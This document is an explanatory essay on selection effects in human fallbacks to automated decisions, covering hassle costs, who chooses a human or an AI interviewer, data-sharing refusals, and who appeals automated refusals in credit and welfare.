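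For Rc to be larger than Rn, the reviewer must also be more likely to overturn wrong decisions than correct ones. *Conceptualising Contestability* (2021), an analysis of submissions on how people should be able to contest algorithmic decisions, notes that the complaint and appeal bodies suggested in many submissions exist to catch human errors and biases. It leaves open whether a reviewer could rely on the information the algorithm used. If she can't see that information, an applicant with a strong case may have little more to gain from review than one with a weak case.

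### Hassle as a screen

Tedious procedures, like fees, can put off people with weak claims. In the well-known paper *Targeting Transfers through Restrictions on Recipients*, the economists Albert Nichols and Richard Zeckhauser (1982) asked how a government can direct payments to the people who need them most when it cannot observe need directly. One of their answers was an "ordeal", a burden that benefits nobody but that people must bear to qualify. If a payment is worth 100 units of well-being to one person and 10 to another, an ordeal that takes 11 units from each will deter only the second. They suggested that the tedious paperwork and demeaning tests of many welfare programmes may work this way.

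Raising the hassle from 15 to 30 in the loan example works this way. An applicant who is a poor risk and one who was misread face the same hassle, but the misread applicant has more to gain from choosing a human.

However, a slow or unpleasant fallback lacks the compensation that helps make the original argument attractive. In Nichols and Zeckhauser's main examples, the intended recipient gets something in return for the restriction. One limits how much a low-wage worker may earn while receiving a payment. This makes it less tempting for a high-wage worker to cut his earnings and pass as poor, so the government can afford to raise the payment from 1.25 to 1.575, and the low-wage worker ends up slightly better off. A lender that makes its review form twice as long gives the misread applicant nothing in return, unless it uses the staff time it saves to look at her case more carefully.

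Nichols and Zeckhauser also required that restrictions burden "impostors" substantially more than the people the programme is for. They discussed a little girl with viral encephalitis who preferred to be at home. Medicaid, the American public health insurance programme for people on low incomes, would cover her only if she stayed in hospital, until President Reagan had the rule waived for her. The economists did not object to the waiver, but argued that the rule might still be efficient on average, because most people in great medical need would prefer the hospital anyway. They conceded that any workable set of restrictions would deny benefits to some intended recipients.

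### When the cost falls on the wrong people

Whether hassle improves a pool depends on whom it burdens most. In *Who Is Screened Out?*, Deshpande and Li (2019) studied the closing of local US Social Security Administration offices, where staff help people apply for disability benefits. After a closing, applications in the surrounding area fell by 10%, but the number of recipients fell by 16%.

If 100 people had applied and 50 had qualified before the closing, 90 would apply and 42 would qualify after it, which is eight fewer awards from ten fewer applications. Part of the drop in awards may come from people who still applied but filled in the forms badly without help, which would be a different harm caused by the same hassle. The effects were largest for people with little education and for those with moderately severe conditions.

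In an appendix, Deshpande and Li use a single simple model to show that an extra burden can put off mostly the people a programme isn't meant for or mostly the people in need. The first happens if the burden is time, and time is worth more to people who could be working. The second happens if the burden is complicated paperwork, and the people in need find paperwork harder. The second case seems more worrying for fallback channels, because much of the work in asking for a human review is reading a notice, understanding a reason and writing a reply.

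A second model in the appendix suggests why moderately severe cases can drop out first. It uses nearly the same choice rule, in which a person applies if the chance of approval, multiplied by the gain over working, exceeds the burden of applying. People with very severe conditions still apply because they are almost certain to be approved. Some people in better health also apply because they have few skills and would earn little by working. The people in between drop out. In a fallback channel, these would be people with a good but arguable case and a tolerable alternative.

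There is also evidence that a small hurdle can help. *Self-Targeting* (Alatas, Banerjee and colleagues, 2016) compared Indonesian villages where people had to apply for a cash transfer with villages where officials enrolled people automatically, using the same asset test. The beneficiaries were substantially poorer where people had to apply. A modest hurdle can have this effect when the check behind it is good, because people who expect to fail the check don't bother to apply. Making it slightly harder to apply did not improve targeting further. In a 2013 working paper on the experiment, Olken and colleagues explain that theory gives no clear prediction, because an hour of waiting costs a rich person more money but may reduce a poor person's well-being more.

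The Indonesian and American results are compatible. Having to ask at all puts off some people with weak cases, and review on request already requires people to ask. Neither study gives much reason to think that extra forms or longer waits would improve the pool of people who ask for review. Both studies are about welfare benefits, though, where applicants are not challenging an earlier decision.

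Property tax appeals are closer to a fallback channel. Cook County in Illinois, which includes Chicago, values homes with a machine-learning model, and owners can appeal first to the assessor's office and then to a review board. Liu analysed appeals from 2021 to 2024 and found that about 13% of homes had an appeal in a given year. If one home's assessed value was 2.7 times another's, it was 6.5 percentage points more likely to have an appeal, and its owner was also more likely to win. The tax is proportional to the valuation, so the same percentage reduction saves the owner of a more expensive home more money.

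Owners in neighbourhoods with more Black and Hispanic residents appealed less often and were less likely to hire a professional to represent them, but those who did appeal won more often and got somewhat larger reductions. The choice rule predicts this pattern if appealing is more burdensome for these owners, since only those with a strong claim would then find it worthwhile. Liu considers the pattern consistent with owners appealing when their valuation is obviously too high. The data do not show how many owners who didn't appeal also had valuations that were too high. At least in Chicago, the appeals did not undo the new model's gains in fairness.

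Some requirements are easier to meet for people with good claims. Getting a letter from a creditor to confirm that a debt belongs to someone else is a modest nuisance for an applicant who is telling the truth, but an applicant who does owe the money can't honestly get one. *Incentives to Offer Algorithmic Recourse* (2023) models another useful kind of requirement, in which a rejected applicant completes steps that make her a better customer. Its example is Path to Apple Card, a programme that Apple offers to only some of the people whose credit card applications it rejects. Apple therefore does some of the sorting before any applicant makes a choice.

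## Who chooses a human before the decision is made?

Researchers have rarely been able to observe people opting out of a real automated decision. The closest evidence is Jabarian and Henkel's hiring experiment in the Philippines, which suggests advantageous selection among applicants who chose a human interviewer. Research on insurance and credit suggests the opposite, because people who decline to share extra data about themselves tend to be worse risks. Both patterns make sense if people choose the option they expect to make them look good.

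### A choice of interviewer

The recruitment firm, PSG Global Solutions, finds customer service staff for large American and European companies. Between March and June 2025 it received 70,884 applications for jobs paying roughly $280 to $435 a month. Of the 67,056 eligible applications, it randomly assigned 13,557 to a human interviewer, 40,103 to an AI voice agent, and 13,396 to a choice between the two.

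Human recruiters and the AI agent used the same interview guide, which covered working hours, experience and career goals and left room for follow-up questions. Applicants then took a test of English and analytical skills, and a human recruiter used the interview and the scores to decide whether to make an offer, so the choice concerned only who asked the questions. Earlier in the process, the firm used an algorithm to screen out the online applications that gave the least detail, but the experiment offered no choice about that step.

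Among applicants who chose an interviewer, 78% took the AI. The share was 69% among people who walked into a recruitment centre and 82% among those who applied online. Part of this difference may come from who asked them to choose. At the centres, human recruiters asked, and it is a little awkward to tell a recruiter that you would rather talk to a machine. Online applicants could choose once their invitation arrived. If they didn't answer in time, the AI agent phoned them, explained how it worked and asked them to choose.

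The AI was also quicker to interview applicants because it was available at any hour, including straight after the invitation. Among online applicants who eventually started a job, the median wait for an interview was 0.32 days with the AI and 0.51 days with a human. The average waits were 0.56 and 1.93 days, so some people waited much longer for a human. Applicants in this market often apply to several firms at once and benefit from an early interview. The advantage disappeared later, because recruiters took a median of 6.7 days to decide after an AI interview and 2.6 days after their own, but applicants are unlikely to have known this when they chose.

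A lender or employer that finds most people are content with automated decisions should check how long they would have had to wait for a person to decide.

### How much stronger were the people who chose a human?

The test scores measure quality independently of a recruiter's opinion of the interview. The table shows the averages that Jabarian and Henkel report for applicants who chose their interviewer and for those who had no choice.

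| Applicants | Language test (out of 6) | Analytical test (out of 100) |
|---|---|---|
| Chose a human | 3.37 | 49.77 |
| Had to take a human | 3.24 | 48.58 |
| Had to take the AI | 3.15 | 48.13 |
| Chose the AI | 3.14 | 47.54 |

People who chose a human scored 0.23 points higher on the language test than people who chose the AI, and 2.23 points higher on the analytical test. Both gaps are modest but statistically significant, and they remain after adjustment for factors such as gender and how the applicant heard about the job. A full point on the language scale is the difference between neighbouring levels of English, such as lower and upper intermediate.

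Some of the gap may come from the interviewer's effect on applicants rather than from their choices. Applicants took the test after the interview, so the interviewer could have affected how hard they tried or whether they reached the test. The two middle rows of the table suggest the size of this effect. These applicants were assigned to their groups at random, so the groups should have been equally able at the start, yet those with a human interviewer scored 0.09 points higher in language. If interviewers had the same effect on the people who chose them, sorting accounts for about 0.14 of the 0.23-point gap in language. The same subtraction leaves about 1.8 of the 2.23 points on the analytical test.

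In *The Cognitive, Behavioral, and Strategic Impacts of Voice AI*, Jabarian and Henkel (2025) compared people who chose a human or AI interviewer with people who were assigned the same type. They had committed to these comparisons before the experiment began. People who chose a human scored higher than those assigned one, while people who chose the AI scored lower than those assigned it. But three of the four differences were no longer statistically significant after adjustment.

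The comparison was likely to find only a small difference for applicants who chose the AI. Because 78% of applicants choose it when they can, a random group consists mostly of people who would have chosen it anyway. Even if those who chose the AI differed clearly from those who chose a human, they would be only slightly below the average. Those who chose a human are a minority and can differ from the average by much more, which is roughly what the table shows.

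Stronger applicants were probably somewhat more likely to choose a human, but the experiment gives only an imprecise estimate of the difference. The scores also cover only applicants who finished both the interview and the test, so they leave out anyone who asked for a human and then took a job elsewhere before the interview.

These figures come from the August 2025 version of the paper. The abstract of Jabarian and Henkel's September 2026 revision omits the choice and focuses on the two groups that had no choice. According to *From Matching Models to Recruiting Agents*, the revision's main estimates are based on the 53,660 applications in those groups, so the sorting result is best treated as a secondary finding.

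### Did choosing a human help?

Choosing a human interviewer probably didn't improve the average applicant's chance of an offer. When applicants had no choice of interviewer, 9.73% of those assigned to the AI received an offer, compared with 8.70% of those assigned to a human, so p_H − p_A in the choice rule was about minus one percentage point. Applicants had little chance of knowing this, and even the firm's recruiters tended to guess wrong. In Jabarian and Henkel's survey, 36% of the recruiters expected AI interviews to lead to fewer offers and only 15% expected more.

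Strong applicants may have faced different odds, because recruiters weighed interview and language test scores differently depending on whether a human or the AI had held the interview. At the recruitment centres, an interview score one standard deviation higher went with a 10-point higher chance of an offer after a human interview, but only a 7-point higher chance after an AI one. For the language test, the same difference in score went with an 11.5-point higher chance after a human interview and a 13.7-point higher chance after an AI one. So applicants who were good in conversation had some reason to prefer a human, and those who were good at tests had some reason to prefer the AI.

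The people who chose a human had better test scores, which alone should have made them more likely to choose the AI. Perhaps they were also better in conversation, or thought they were. They may also have preferred to talk to a person, which the choice rule represents as the extra value v. Attitudes to AI seem to have played a part. Among survey respondents who expected AI to be good for them at work, 77% had chosen the AI interviewer, compared with 65% of those who expected it to be bad for them. Even most of the pessimists had chosen the AI, though only 14% of the people invited to the survey completed it.

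Jabarian and Reshidi assume in their follow-up model that applicants pick the method they expect will make them look stronger. According to Chicago Booth's summary, an employer that offers this choice but ignores what applicants chose makes more hires, including more poor matches, and ends up worse off. Letting applicants choose their evaluator can therefore make them look better without helping the employer identify the strongest ones, even when those who choose a human are slightly stronger on average.

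### Wanting an opt-out and using one

Surveys suggest that people like having an opt-out. In the American experiment by Wang and colleagues, respondents chose between two systems at a time. The opt-out's 13-point effect therefore means they picked systems with an opt-out about 56% of the time and systems without one about 44% of the time, averaged over all other features.

Human involvement in the decision mattered about twice as much to respondents. It raised the probability that they picked a system by 0.272, almost as much as the 0.285 increase from cutting wrongful rejections from 30% to 10% of qualified applicants. "Human involvement" meant either that the AI made suggestions and a human decided, or that the AI screened applicants first and a human decided among those who passed.

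Respondents valued an opt-out just as much in systems where a human decided anyway, which suggests that they didn't want it mainly to get a human decision. As noted earlier, they also valued it no more when the system made more mistakes. People may like to have a choice, whatever they would do with it. Or respondents may have treated each feature as a good thing to have without working out what it would do for them. The two arrangements for human involvement give some support to this second explanation. A human sees the applications that the AI would reject only when the AI makes suggestions, which should matter more when the AI rejects many good candidates. Yet respondents preferred this arrangement by only three percentage points, and the preference was no greater at a high error rate.

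How much people value an option is a poor guide to how many will use it. Travellers pay more for tickets they can cancel, and most of them take the trip. An applicant may be glad that an employer offers a human evaluation and still choose the automated one because she expects to do well or wants an answer today. The people who opt out could be a small and unusual part of the group that wants the option to exist, and asking people what they would choose in a hypothetical case does not identify them.

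A low opt-out rate doesn't necessarily mean that people approve of the automated process, because some will go through a process they dislike if they need the job. Respondents rated their intention to apply to employers that use AI hiring at 3.24 out of 5, but the legitimacy of such hiring at only 2.85.

The fact that 78% of Filipino applicants took the AI interviewer need not conflict with the American preference for human involvement, because a human made the decision whichever interviewer the applicants chose. They could have the quick interview and still keep what the American respondents valued most. The 22% who asked for a human may therefore understate how many would ask if the machine made the decision, though the Filipino applicants and American respondents differ in so many other ways that this is only a guess.

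### When people expect the human to be biased

People's choice between a machine and a human also depends on which human they imagine. In *Aversion to Hiring Algorithms* (Dargnies, Hakimov and Kübler, 2024), participants did a set of tasks and then chose whether a manager or an algorithm should decide between them and another worker. Most preferred the manager. More chose the algorithm when they knew that it did not use their gender to predict their performance. Explaining in detail how the algorithm worked made no such difference.

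In the first study in *Biased Humans, (Un)Biased Algorithms?* (Pethig and Kroenung, 2023), unemployed women could choose whether an algorithm or a person evaluated their employment chances. They were more likely to choose the algorithm if the person was a man. A later study in the paper suggests that they saw the algorithm as more objective than the man.

Field evidence from technology recruitment fits this. Avery, Leibbrandt and Vecci (2024), in *Does Artificial Intelligence Help or Hurt Gender Diversity?*, found that using AI narrowed the gender gap in completing applications, and their survey suggests that women expected less bias from it. In the Philippine experiment, 5.98% of survey respondents with a human interviewer reported gender discrimination, compared with 3.30% of those with the AI. Few people reported any, so the exact size of the difference is uncertain.

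Expectations about the human evaluator can keep people the algorithm misjudges out of the fallback pool. An employer's algorithm might underrate people who have taken career breaks, which are more common among women. The women it underrates would have the most to gain from a human evaluation, but many of them would not ask for one if they expected a sceptical male manager. An employer could change who opts out of the algorithm just by saying who the human evaluators are.

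Self-confidence matters for the staff too. Dargnies and her co-authors also let managers hand the hiring decision to the algorithm, but most chose to decide themselves. The managers were on average overconfident about how well they picked workers, and became more willing to use the algorithm after getting feedback on their performance. Staff who handle cases in a fallback channel may well similarly overestimate how much they add.

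### Leaving without asking for a human

Where an employer offers no opt-out, people can still avoid automated assessment by hanging up on an AI interviewer, abandoning a video assessment halfway or never applying. This is a hidden opt-out, but people who take it never get a human decision from that employer, and its records list them as candidates who lost interest.

Jabarian and Henkel classified AI interviews from their transcripts and found that the applicant refused to continue with an AI in about 5% of them. Another 7% broke down because the system failed, which may also have lost the firm some good candidates. When applicants had the choice, 22% asked for a human, so most people who preferred a human seem to have put up with the AI when it was the only interviewer on offer. Refusals are therefore evidence of only the strongest objections, and incomplete evidence even of those, because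 an applicant who saw the invitation and never answered the phone leaves no transcript.

Some people leave even earlier. *AI-Enabled Job Markets & Market Participation* describes a field experiment in which 4,562 jobseekers received different information about whether AI or a human would match them with employers. Participation was about a quarter lower, at about 30 rather than 40 out of 100 people, among those told it would be AI than among those told it would be a human or told nothing about the source.

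That is a large effect, but smaller than opinion surveys suggest. Wang and colleagues cite a Pew survey in which about two-thirds of Americans said they would not want to apply to an employer that uses AI to help make hiring decisions. The jobseekers who stayed away may have had reasons other than wanting a human. The experiment is about how AI changes people's expectations of competition, and someone who expects AI matching to bring in many rivals could give up for that reason alone.

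Dropout figures are also hard to interpret because any extra interview will put some people off. If 20% of candidates abandon an AI-assessed video interview, some of them would have abandoned an interview with a person too. *The Supply Effects of Additional Screening in Recruitment*, a registered trial, has a design that can separate dropout caused by the AI from dropout caused by the extra interview. Some applicants only have to confirm that they are still interested, some must record a video for an AI to assess, and some must attend a video call with a human interviewer. The difference in dropout between the last two groups measures the hidden opt-out much better than the dropout rate from AI interviews does, although recording a video alone also differs from talking to somebody.

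The effect on the employer depends heavily on whether the people who leave are strong or weak candidates. Strong candidates have other offers and can easily walk away, while weak ones may expect the assessment to expose them. If the strong candidates leave, the remaining applicant pool is weaker, and the employer can't learn why from its opt-out figures, if it keeps any.

### People who decline to share data

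Some car insurers offer drivers a related choice, giving a discount to those who let the company track how they drive for a few months. Jin and Vasserman (2021), in *Buying Data from Consumers*, studied such a programme at a large American insurer and found that safer drivers were more likely to sign up, so those who declined were worse risks on average. The drivers who signed up also became about 30% safer while they were monitored, so comparing the two groups' accidents during those months would exaggerate how different the groups were to begin with.

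For example, suppose an insurer covers four drivers with expected claims of $400, $600, $800 and $1,000 a year, and charges each of them the average, $700. It then offers to monitor anyone who agrees and charge them their own expected cost. Each driver would pay up to $120 to avoid being tracked. The safest driver saves $300 by signing up, so she does. The other three cost $800 on average, so their price rises to $800. Now the $600 driver can save $200, and she signs up too. The price for the remaining two rises to $900. The $800 driver would save only $100 by signing up, which is less than $120, so he declines and the process stops.

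The unravelling stops partway here. The drivers who decline are worse on average, but one of them declines only because he values his privacy, and he now pays $100 more than he costs to insure. The larger the nuisance, the more drivers like him there are. Jin and Vasserman found that such obstacles kept many people out of the real programme, so a refusal is much weaker evidence about any individual driver than the average suggests.

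*Open Banking* (He, Huang and Zhou, 2023), the best-known analysis for credit, presents a theoretical model of a market in which borrowers can let new lenders see the transaction records held by their bank. Lenders infer credit quality from whether a borrower shares, so refusing also gives them information. In some versions of the model, the option to share leaves every borrower worse off, even though sharing is voluntary. The model shows how adverse selection among people who decline could arise and how lenders could exploit it, but it does not measure how risky real refusers are.

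### Why hiring and credit may sort in opposite directions

These cases differ mainly in what a person can hide. Applicants in the Philippines took the same language and analytical test whichever interviewer they chose, and a recruiter saw the scores either way, so a weak applicant could not conceal poor English by choosing a human. Drivers who decline monitoring, however, conceal how they drive, which most benefits those with the worst habits.

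Rewards have the same effect. The insurer gives safe drivers a discount for accepting monitoring, so the lowest-risk drivers have a direct reason to choose automated monitoring. The recruitment firm offered no better terms to applicants who chose the AI, only an earlier interview, which appeals to weak applicants as much as to strong ones.

Declining to share data also differs from asking for a human. A formula still sets the price for a driver who refuses tracking, but it uses less information. Studies of such refusals are therefore good evidence about people who want to avoid scrutiny, and weaker evidence about people who think a human would understand their case better. A real opt-out from automated lending would attract both groups.

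Two people might apply to a lender whose algorithm reads their bank transactions. One has no salary because he is living on a severance payment until his pension starts, and he wants to explain this to somebody. The other has missed several rent payments and wants a loan officer to decide without seeing them. If opting out of the automated decision also means that the lender doesn't collect the transactions, both will opt out, and the second applicant may well get a loan he can't repay. If the loan officer sees the same transactions as the algorithm, the first applicant can still explain his situation, but the second has much less to gain from opting out.

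Based on the hiring and insurance studies, an opt-out that changes only who decides should attract a stronger pool of applicants than one that also lets people withhold information. A lender could test this prediction by randomly varying whether its loan officers receive the data the algorithm would have used.

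## Who asks for review after an automated refusal?

A refused applicant has more reason to want a human than someone who opts out in advance. But her case reaches one only if she learns that a machine made the decision, knows that she may ask for a person, decides that asking is worth the trouble, and files the request. She can ask without knowing why she was refused, but then she has little to show the reviewer.

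Small differences between people at each step add up to large differences in who asks for review. Suppose a lender's algorithm refuses equal numbers of well-educated and less educated applicants, and 80% of the first group and 60% of the second get through each of the five steps. About 33 of every 100 refused well-educated applicants will file a request, compared with about 8 of every 100 less educated ones. Reviewers will see about four well-educated applicants for each less educated one, even if the algorithm misjudges both groups equally often.

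### Learning that a machine decided

Wulf and Seizov (2022), in *Please understand we cannot provide further information*, surveyed 835 people in Britain and found that 56% could not say whether an algorithm had ever made a decision about them. The rest split almost evenly between yes and no. Most respondents had been to university and often shopped online, so the general public may well know less.

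Some organisations don't tell people that an automated system refused them. Custers and Heijne (2022), in *The right of access in automated decision-making*, describe a complaint against Caixabank Payments, a Spanish company that had refused a man a credit card. He asked for his data, thought the answer incomplete and complained to the Spanish data protection authority, which agreed with him. The company had not told him that an automated system had made the decision, nor explained the logic behind it. He found out only because he was suspicious enough to ask and persisted after getting an incomplete answer.

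In 2013, Michigan began using an automated system, MiDAS, to process unemployment claims. The system flagged 53,633 cases as fraud between late 2013 and mid-2015, according to Michigan Public's *State review* (2016). The state's Auditor General found that many of the people accused had never received notice of the decision (Michigan Public, 2016), and that only 8% of the fraud findings that were appealed were upheld. When the state later reviewed some of the flagged cases itself, it found that the system had been wrong in 93% of them.

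The two figures suggest that people who never appealed had cases about as good as those of people who did. The comparison is rough, because the state may not have picked typical cases for its review, and a fraud finding can be overturned on appeal for reasons other than a software error. Errors were so common that appellants could hardly have had much stronger cases than everyone else. At a lender whose algorithm is usually right, the people who ask for review could differ far more from those who don't. But a missing notice keeps people from asking whether their cases are good or bad.

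### Finding out why

In 2020 and 2021, Custers and Heijne asked the data protection authorities of 30 European countries what organisations provide when somebody requests information about an automated decision. Twenty-one replied. Of the ten authorities that answered the question about how the algorithm works, seven said organisations generally don't describe this, although the GDPR requires meaningful information about the logic. Only one authority in eight said organisations set out the pros and cons for the person concerned. Many authorities left these questions blank because they had no information, so the answers are closer to impressions than to measurements. Ten authorities also said organisations cite trade secrets or intellectual property when people complain about access, a defence that the CJEU has since narrowed.

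Wulf and Seizov used their rights under the GDPR to ask 100 companies and public bodies in and outside Germany how they used AI and automated decisions. Thirty-one replied that they used neither. Of the other 69, only 18, or about one in four, answered fully. Across the whole sample, 32 organisations merely copied out their privacy policy or pointed to it. The sample is not representative, because the researchers wrote to organisations with which they or their colleagues already had accounts. They also asked as ordinary customers, and a lender might take more care over a letter from someone it has just refused.

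In the Hamburg case mentioned earlier, several rejected card applicants asked why they had been refused, and the company did not give them adequate information, according to the data protection authority's own statement, *Zwischenbilanz 2025* (HmbBfDI, 2025). The company has since accepted the fine of 492,000 euros, which the authority had reduced considerably because the company cooperated and worked to improve how it handles such requests.

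The refusal must have surprised these customers, which gave them an advantage that many misjudged applicants lack. Someone with a mediocre record and another person's debt on her file may find the refusal believable and never ask about it. If surprise usually prompts people to ask for review, the fallback pool will contain many strong applicants (advantageous selection) but miss misjudged people whose finances are only fairly good.

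Some misjudgements are also much easier to guess than others. *Fully automated decision making AI systems*, a 2019 ICO post by Binns and Gallo, describes two common ways a machine-learning system misjudges someone. The person may be an outlier whose circumstances differ from those in the training data, or the designers may have made a poor choice, such as grouping everyone aged 20 to 39 together. The man living on severance pay until his pension starts can guess that his situation confused the software. A 38-year-old whom the model treats like a 20-year-old cannot guess that, and if the model uses hundreds of factors, even a careful explanation may not help her much.

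### Knowing the right and thinking it worthwhile

In the Dutch survey mentioned earlier, nearly two in five people did not know they had a right to human intervention. People seem to know more about their right to information. Only 13% of Wulf and Seizov's respondents were unaware that they could ask how an organisation processes their data. Another 77% had never felt the need to ask, and 10% had made at least one request.

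The 77% does not necessarily mean that people are content, because more than half of the respondents did not know whether an algorithm had ever decided anything about them, and people are unlikely to question a decision they don't know about. Asked when a human should review an algorithm's decision, 45% said always, 30% said whenever the decision is negative, 21% said only after a complaint, and 4% said never. So three-quarters wanted a human to review negative decisions without anyone having to request it. Some people with that expectation may assume that a person has already checked their refusal.

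People who know about their right to review still have to believe that using it will help. Michigan Public reported that Blanche Jackson successfully appealed a finding of unemployment fraud, but the state still said afterward that she owed it $4,000. Anyone who heard her story would have had less reason to appeal, even with a strong case.

The chance that a complaint succeeds can also change quickly. In the United States, people can complain about a credit bureau to the Consumer Financial Protection Bureau (CFPB), a federal agency. ProPublica analysed these complaints and found that two of the three big bureaus, TransUnion and Experian, had sharply reduced the share they resolved in the customer's favour. TransUnion's share began to fall in the summer of 2025 and had roughly halved by October. Suppose a correction is worth $100 to someone and disputing the error costs her $30. If her chance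 of success falls from 40% to 20%, her expected gain drops from $40 to $20, which is less than the cost, so she gives up even though the error is still in her file.

It isn't clear how many people have noticed the change. In *What States Can Do Stop Credit Reporting Abuses* (2026), the National Consumer Law Center, an advocacy group, counts 5 million people who complained to the CFPB about credit bureaus in 2025 and says that tens of millions send disputes directly to the bureaus each year.

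Filing a request can take persistence too. Of the 100 organisations that Wulf and Seizov contacted, 64 answered after one message, 21 after two or three, and 15 after four to eight. Those 15 had often ignored the question about AI and sent a generic reply. The average wait was 23 days and the longest was 112. Researchers who need the answers for a paper will keep writing, but an applicant who works shifts and struggles with the language may well stop after the first unhelpful reply, and the organisation will probably treat her enquiry as closed.

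### What people find when somebody helps them

A US Federal Trade Commission (FTC) study of credit reports comes close to showing who would complain if complaining were easy. Maneesha Mithal, an FTC official, described it in testimony to a Senate subcommittee. The researchers selected consumers at random, and 1,001 took part. A trained study associate helped each participant look for possible errors in their reports from the three national credit bureaus. The researchers encouraged anyone who found an error that could affect their credit standing to dispute it through the normal legal process, then drew the reports again to look for changes.

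| Result | Participants | Share of all 1,001 |
|---|---|---|
| Disputed a possible material error | 262 | 26% |
| Got a change to a report | 206 | 21% |
| Had a different credit score afterwards | 129 | 13% |
| Moved to a better risk tier | about 50 | 5% |

Most score changes were small. According to the FTC's press release, about one consumer in 20 had a score change by more than 25 points, and one in 250 by more than 100.

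The coaching removed most of the usual reasons why one person disputes an error and another doesn't. Participants looked at their files whether or not they had been refused. They had help working out what an entry meant and whether it mattered, and encouragement to go through with the dispute. Participants who found paperwork difficult were therefore much more likely to file than they would have been at home.

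Some self-selection remained, because people could decline to take part. A person who suspects a mistake has good reason to accept free help with her credit file, so the study may overstate how common errors are. The FTC matched participants to the public on demographics and credit scores, but this does not correct for any difference in how many of them suspected a mistake. The study also counted any change after a dispute as a confirmed error, though a bureau might change an entry without establishing who was right.

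Serious errors should be more common among people a lender refuses than among the general public. Suppose 50 of 1,000 applicants have an error that substantially lowers their score, in line with the FTC's 5%. If the lender refuses 10% of applicants with accurate files and 40% of those with such an error, it refuses 95 people with accurate files and 20 with a serious error, so about 17% of refused applicants have a serious error. The lender would have refused 5 of those 20 even with accurate files, so 15 people lose a loan because of a mistake in their files.

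Even with a coach, fewer than one in five people who disputed an entry moved to a better risk tier. An applicant can thus be right about an error in her file and still be a poor candidate for the loan. A bank that corrects a wrong balance of $40 but upholds its refusal may have treated her fairly. Organisations should decide whether they are counting wrong data or wrong decisions before they interpret their review figures, because that choice determines whether she counts as misjudged.

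### Who disputes without help

In the CFPB study *Disputes on Consumer Credit Reports*, Sandler (2021) used a sample of about 5 million credit records to see who disputes entries without being coached. He looked for a code that lenders add to an account when the customer disputes it. Among accounts opened from 2012 to 2019, 0.75% of car loans and 2.1% of general credit cards had such a code at some point. The gap between these shares and the FTC's 26% does not show that almost everyone with an error stays silent, because Sandler counted accounts at one bureau, the FTC counted people across three, and his quarterly data miss disputes that the lender settled quickly.

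Sandler's comparison between groups is more useful, and it is evidence against the idea that only people with money and education complain. For car loans, student loans and store cards, the share of people with low credit scores was about twice as high among those who disputed an account as among those who didn't. Disputes were also more common in majority-Black areas, where 2.8% of car loans had a dispute code, compared with 0.8% in majority-White areas. The gap shrank but did not disappear when he controlled for age, credit score and the area's income.

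One likely reason is that American law helps refused applicants check their credit reports. A lender that turns someone down because of a credit report must tell her so, and she can then get a free copy of the report. People with low scores are refused more often, so they receive more of these notices. They may also have more errors on their files, or more to gain from a correction.

A higher dispute rate doesn't prove that a group finds it easier to dispute errors. Suppose 10% of car loans in majority-Black areas and 2% in majority-White areas contained an error, and people disputed only actual errors. The dispute rates of 2.8% and 0.8% would then mean that people disputed 28% of the errors in majority-Black areas and 40% in majority-White areas. Sandler's data don't count undisputed errors, so they can't show which group loses more valid claims.

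The data also don't show how many of the disputes were justified. Just before the dispute code appeared, 39% of the disputed car loans were delinquent, meaning that the lender had recorded missed payments. Some of these borrowers probably just disliked an accurate record, but the delinquency rate doesn't show that many did, because a loan also looks delinquent when the lender wrongly records a payment as missed.

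### The people who would have won on appeal

For welfare, the closures of American Social Security offices give some idea of who gives up when help disappears. The evidence is indirect, because human examiners rather than machines made the disability decisions throughout, and the closures also affected first-time applicants. But Deshpande and Li divided applicants by the eventual outcome of their claims. Applicants whom the examiners refused at first but who won on appeal are particularly relevant to review on request.

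Applications in this group fell by 34% after a local office closed, compared with about 5% among people who never got the benefit and 3% among those with the most severe and lasting conditions. Among those who dropped out, twice as many would have won on appeal as would never have qualified. The closures therefore removed a large share of the strong appeals, mostly before examiners had made a first decision.

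Some of the missing appellants may have applied, been refused and given up without a local office to help them appeal. The records would then list them among those who never qualified. Deshpande and Li found no reason to think that closures changed how examiners decided, but who counts as qualified still depends on who appeals. Either way, fewer people with a winning case reached the appeal stage.

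Applications fell by 14% among people who had not finished high school, 7% among high school graduates and 5% among college graduates. They fell by 11% among people who had earned less than $5,000 a year and by 4% among those who had earned more than $25,000. Claims for mental conditions fell about twice as much as claims for problems such as back pain. Some people found other help. The number of applicants with a representative rose by 26%, though only about 5% had one to begin with.

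Deshpande and Li attribute more of the decline to crowding than to travel, because staff at the remaining offices had less time for each applicant. An online form for requesting human review saves people a trip, but it may do little for someone who needs a person to explain the refusal and help her answer it.

### Counting the requests

British organisations ought to know how many people ask for human review. Binns and Gallo wrote that organisations are expected to record every decision an AI system makes, whether the person requested human intervention or contested the result, and whether the decision changed. A lender could use these records to calculate how often refused applicants ask for review. To learn where the others stopped, it would also need to track steps such as opening the notice or starting the form.

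Complaints to regulators are a poor substitute for these counts. About half of the authorities in Custers and Heijne's survey kept statistics on complaints about access to personal data. Only two mentioned any complaints about automated decisions, and each had just one. The Maltese complaint dated from before the GDPR, and the Spanish one was the credit card case. Organisations seldom explained automated decisions at the time, so it is more likely that few people got far enough to complain than that the decisions rarely caused trouble.

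### Merit or resources?

Whether people ask for review after an automated refusal probably depends on both the merit of their case and their resources, and the balance depends on how much the organisation helps them at the start. Merit counts most when a mistake is easy to see. In the FTC study, 79% of the people who disputed an entry got a change, but trained associates had helped them choose what to dispute. In Cerrone and colleagues' laboratory experiment, where participants had no such help and appeals were free, only about one appeal in four had merit under the algorithm that made mistakes. A high share of justified requests may therefore reflect the quality of the advice as much as the people who ask.

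Resources matter most when people have to find out about the decision and the reason for themselves. The office closures suggest that poorer and less educated people are then the first to drop out, including many who would have won. When the law requires that refused applicants receive a notice and a free report, as in American credit, people with low scores come forward in large numbers. This pool will look less creditworthy than one made up of confident people with good credit, like the customers in Hamburg, but it may include a larger share of all the people the automated system has misjudged.

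## Does asking for a human count against the person?

A loan officer who receives a request for a human decision sees the applicant's file and knows that she asked, which can stigmatize her in three ways. If people who ask are worse risks on average, he can correctly infer a higher risk from her request. He can also give the request too much weight, treating a modest difference between groups as if it settled her case. Or he may resent her for the extra work, whatever he thinks of her finances.

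### What a request can fairly tell a reviewer

Suppose 1,000 people apply for a loan and 800 of them are good risks. Before the algorithm decides, 5% of the good risks and 15% of the bad risks opt out. The loan officer then sees 40 good risks and 30 bad ones, so 57% of the fallback pool is good, compared with 82% of the applicants who stay with the algorithm. If the officer knew only that an applicant had opted out, he would be right to lower his estimate of the chance that the applicant is a good risk from 80% to 57%.

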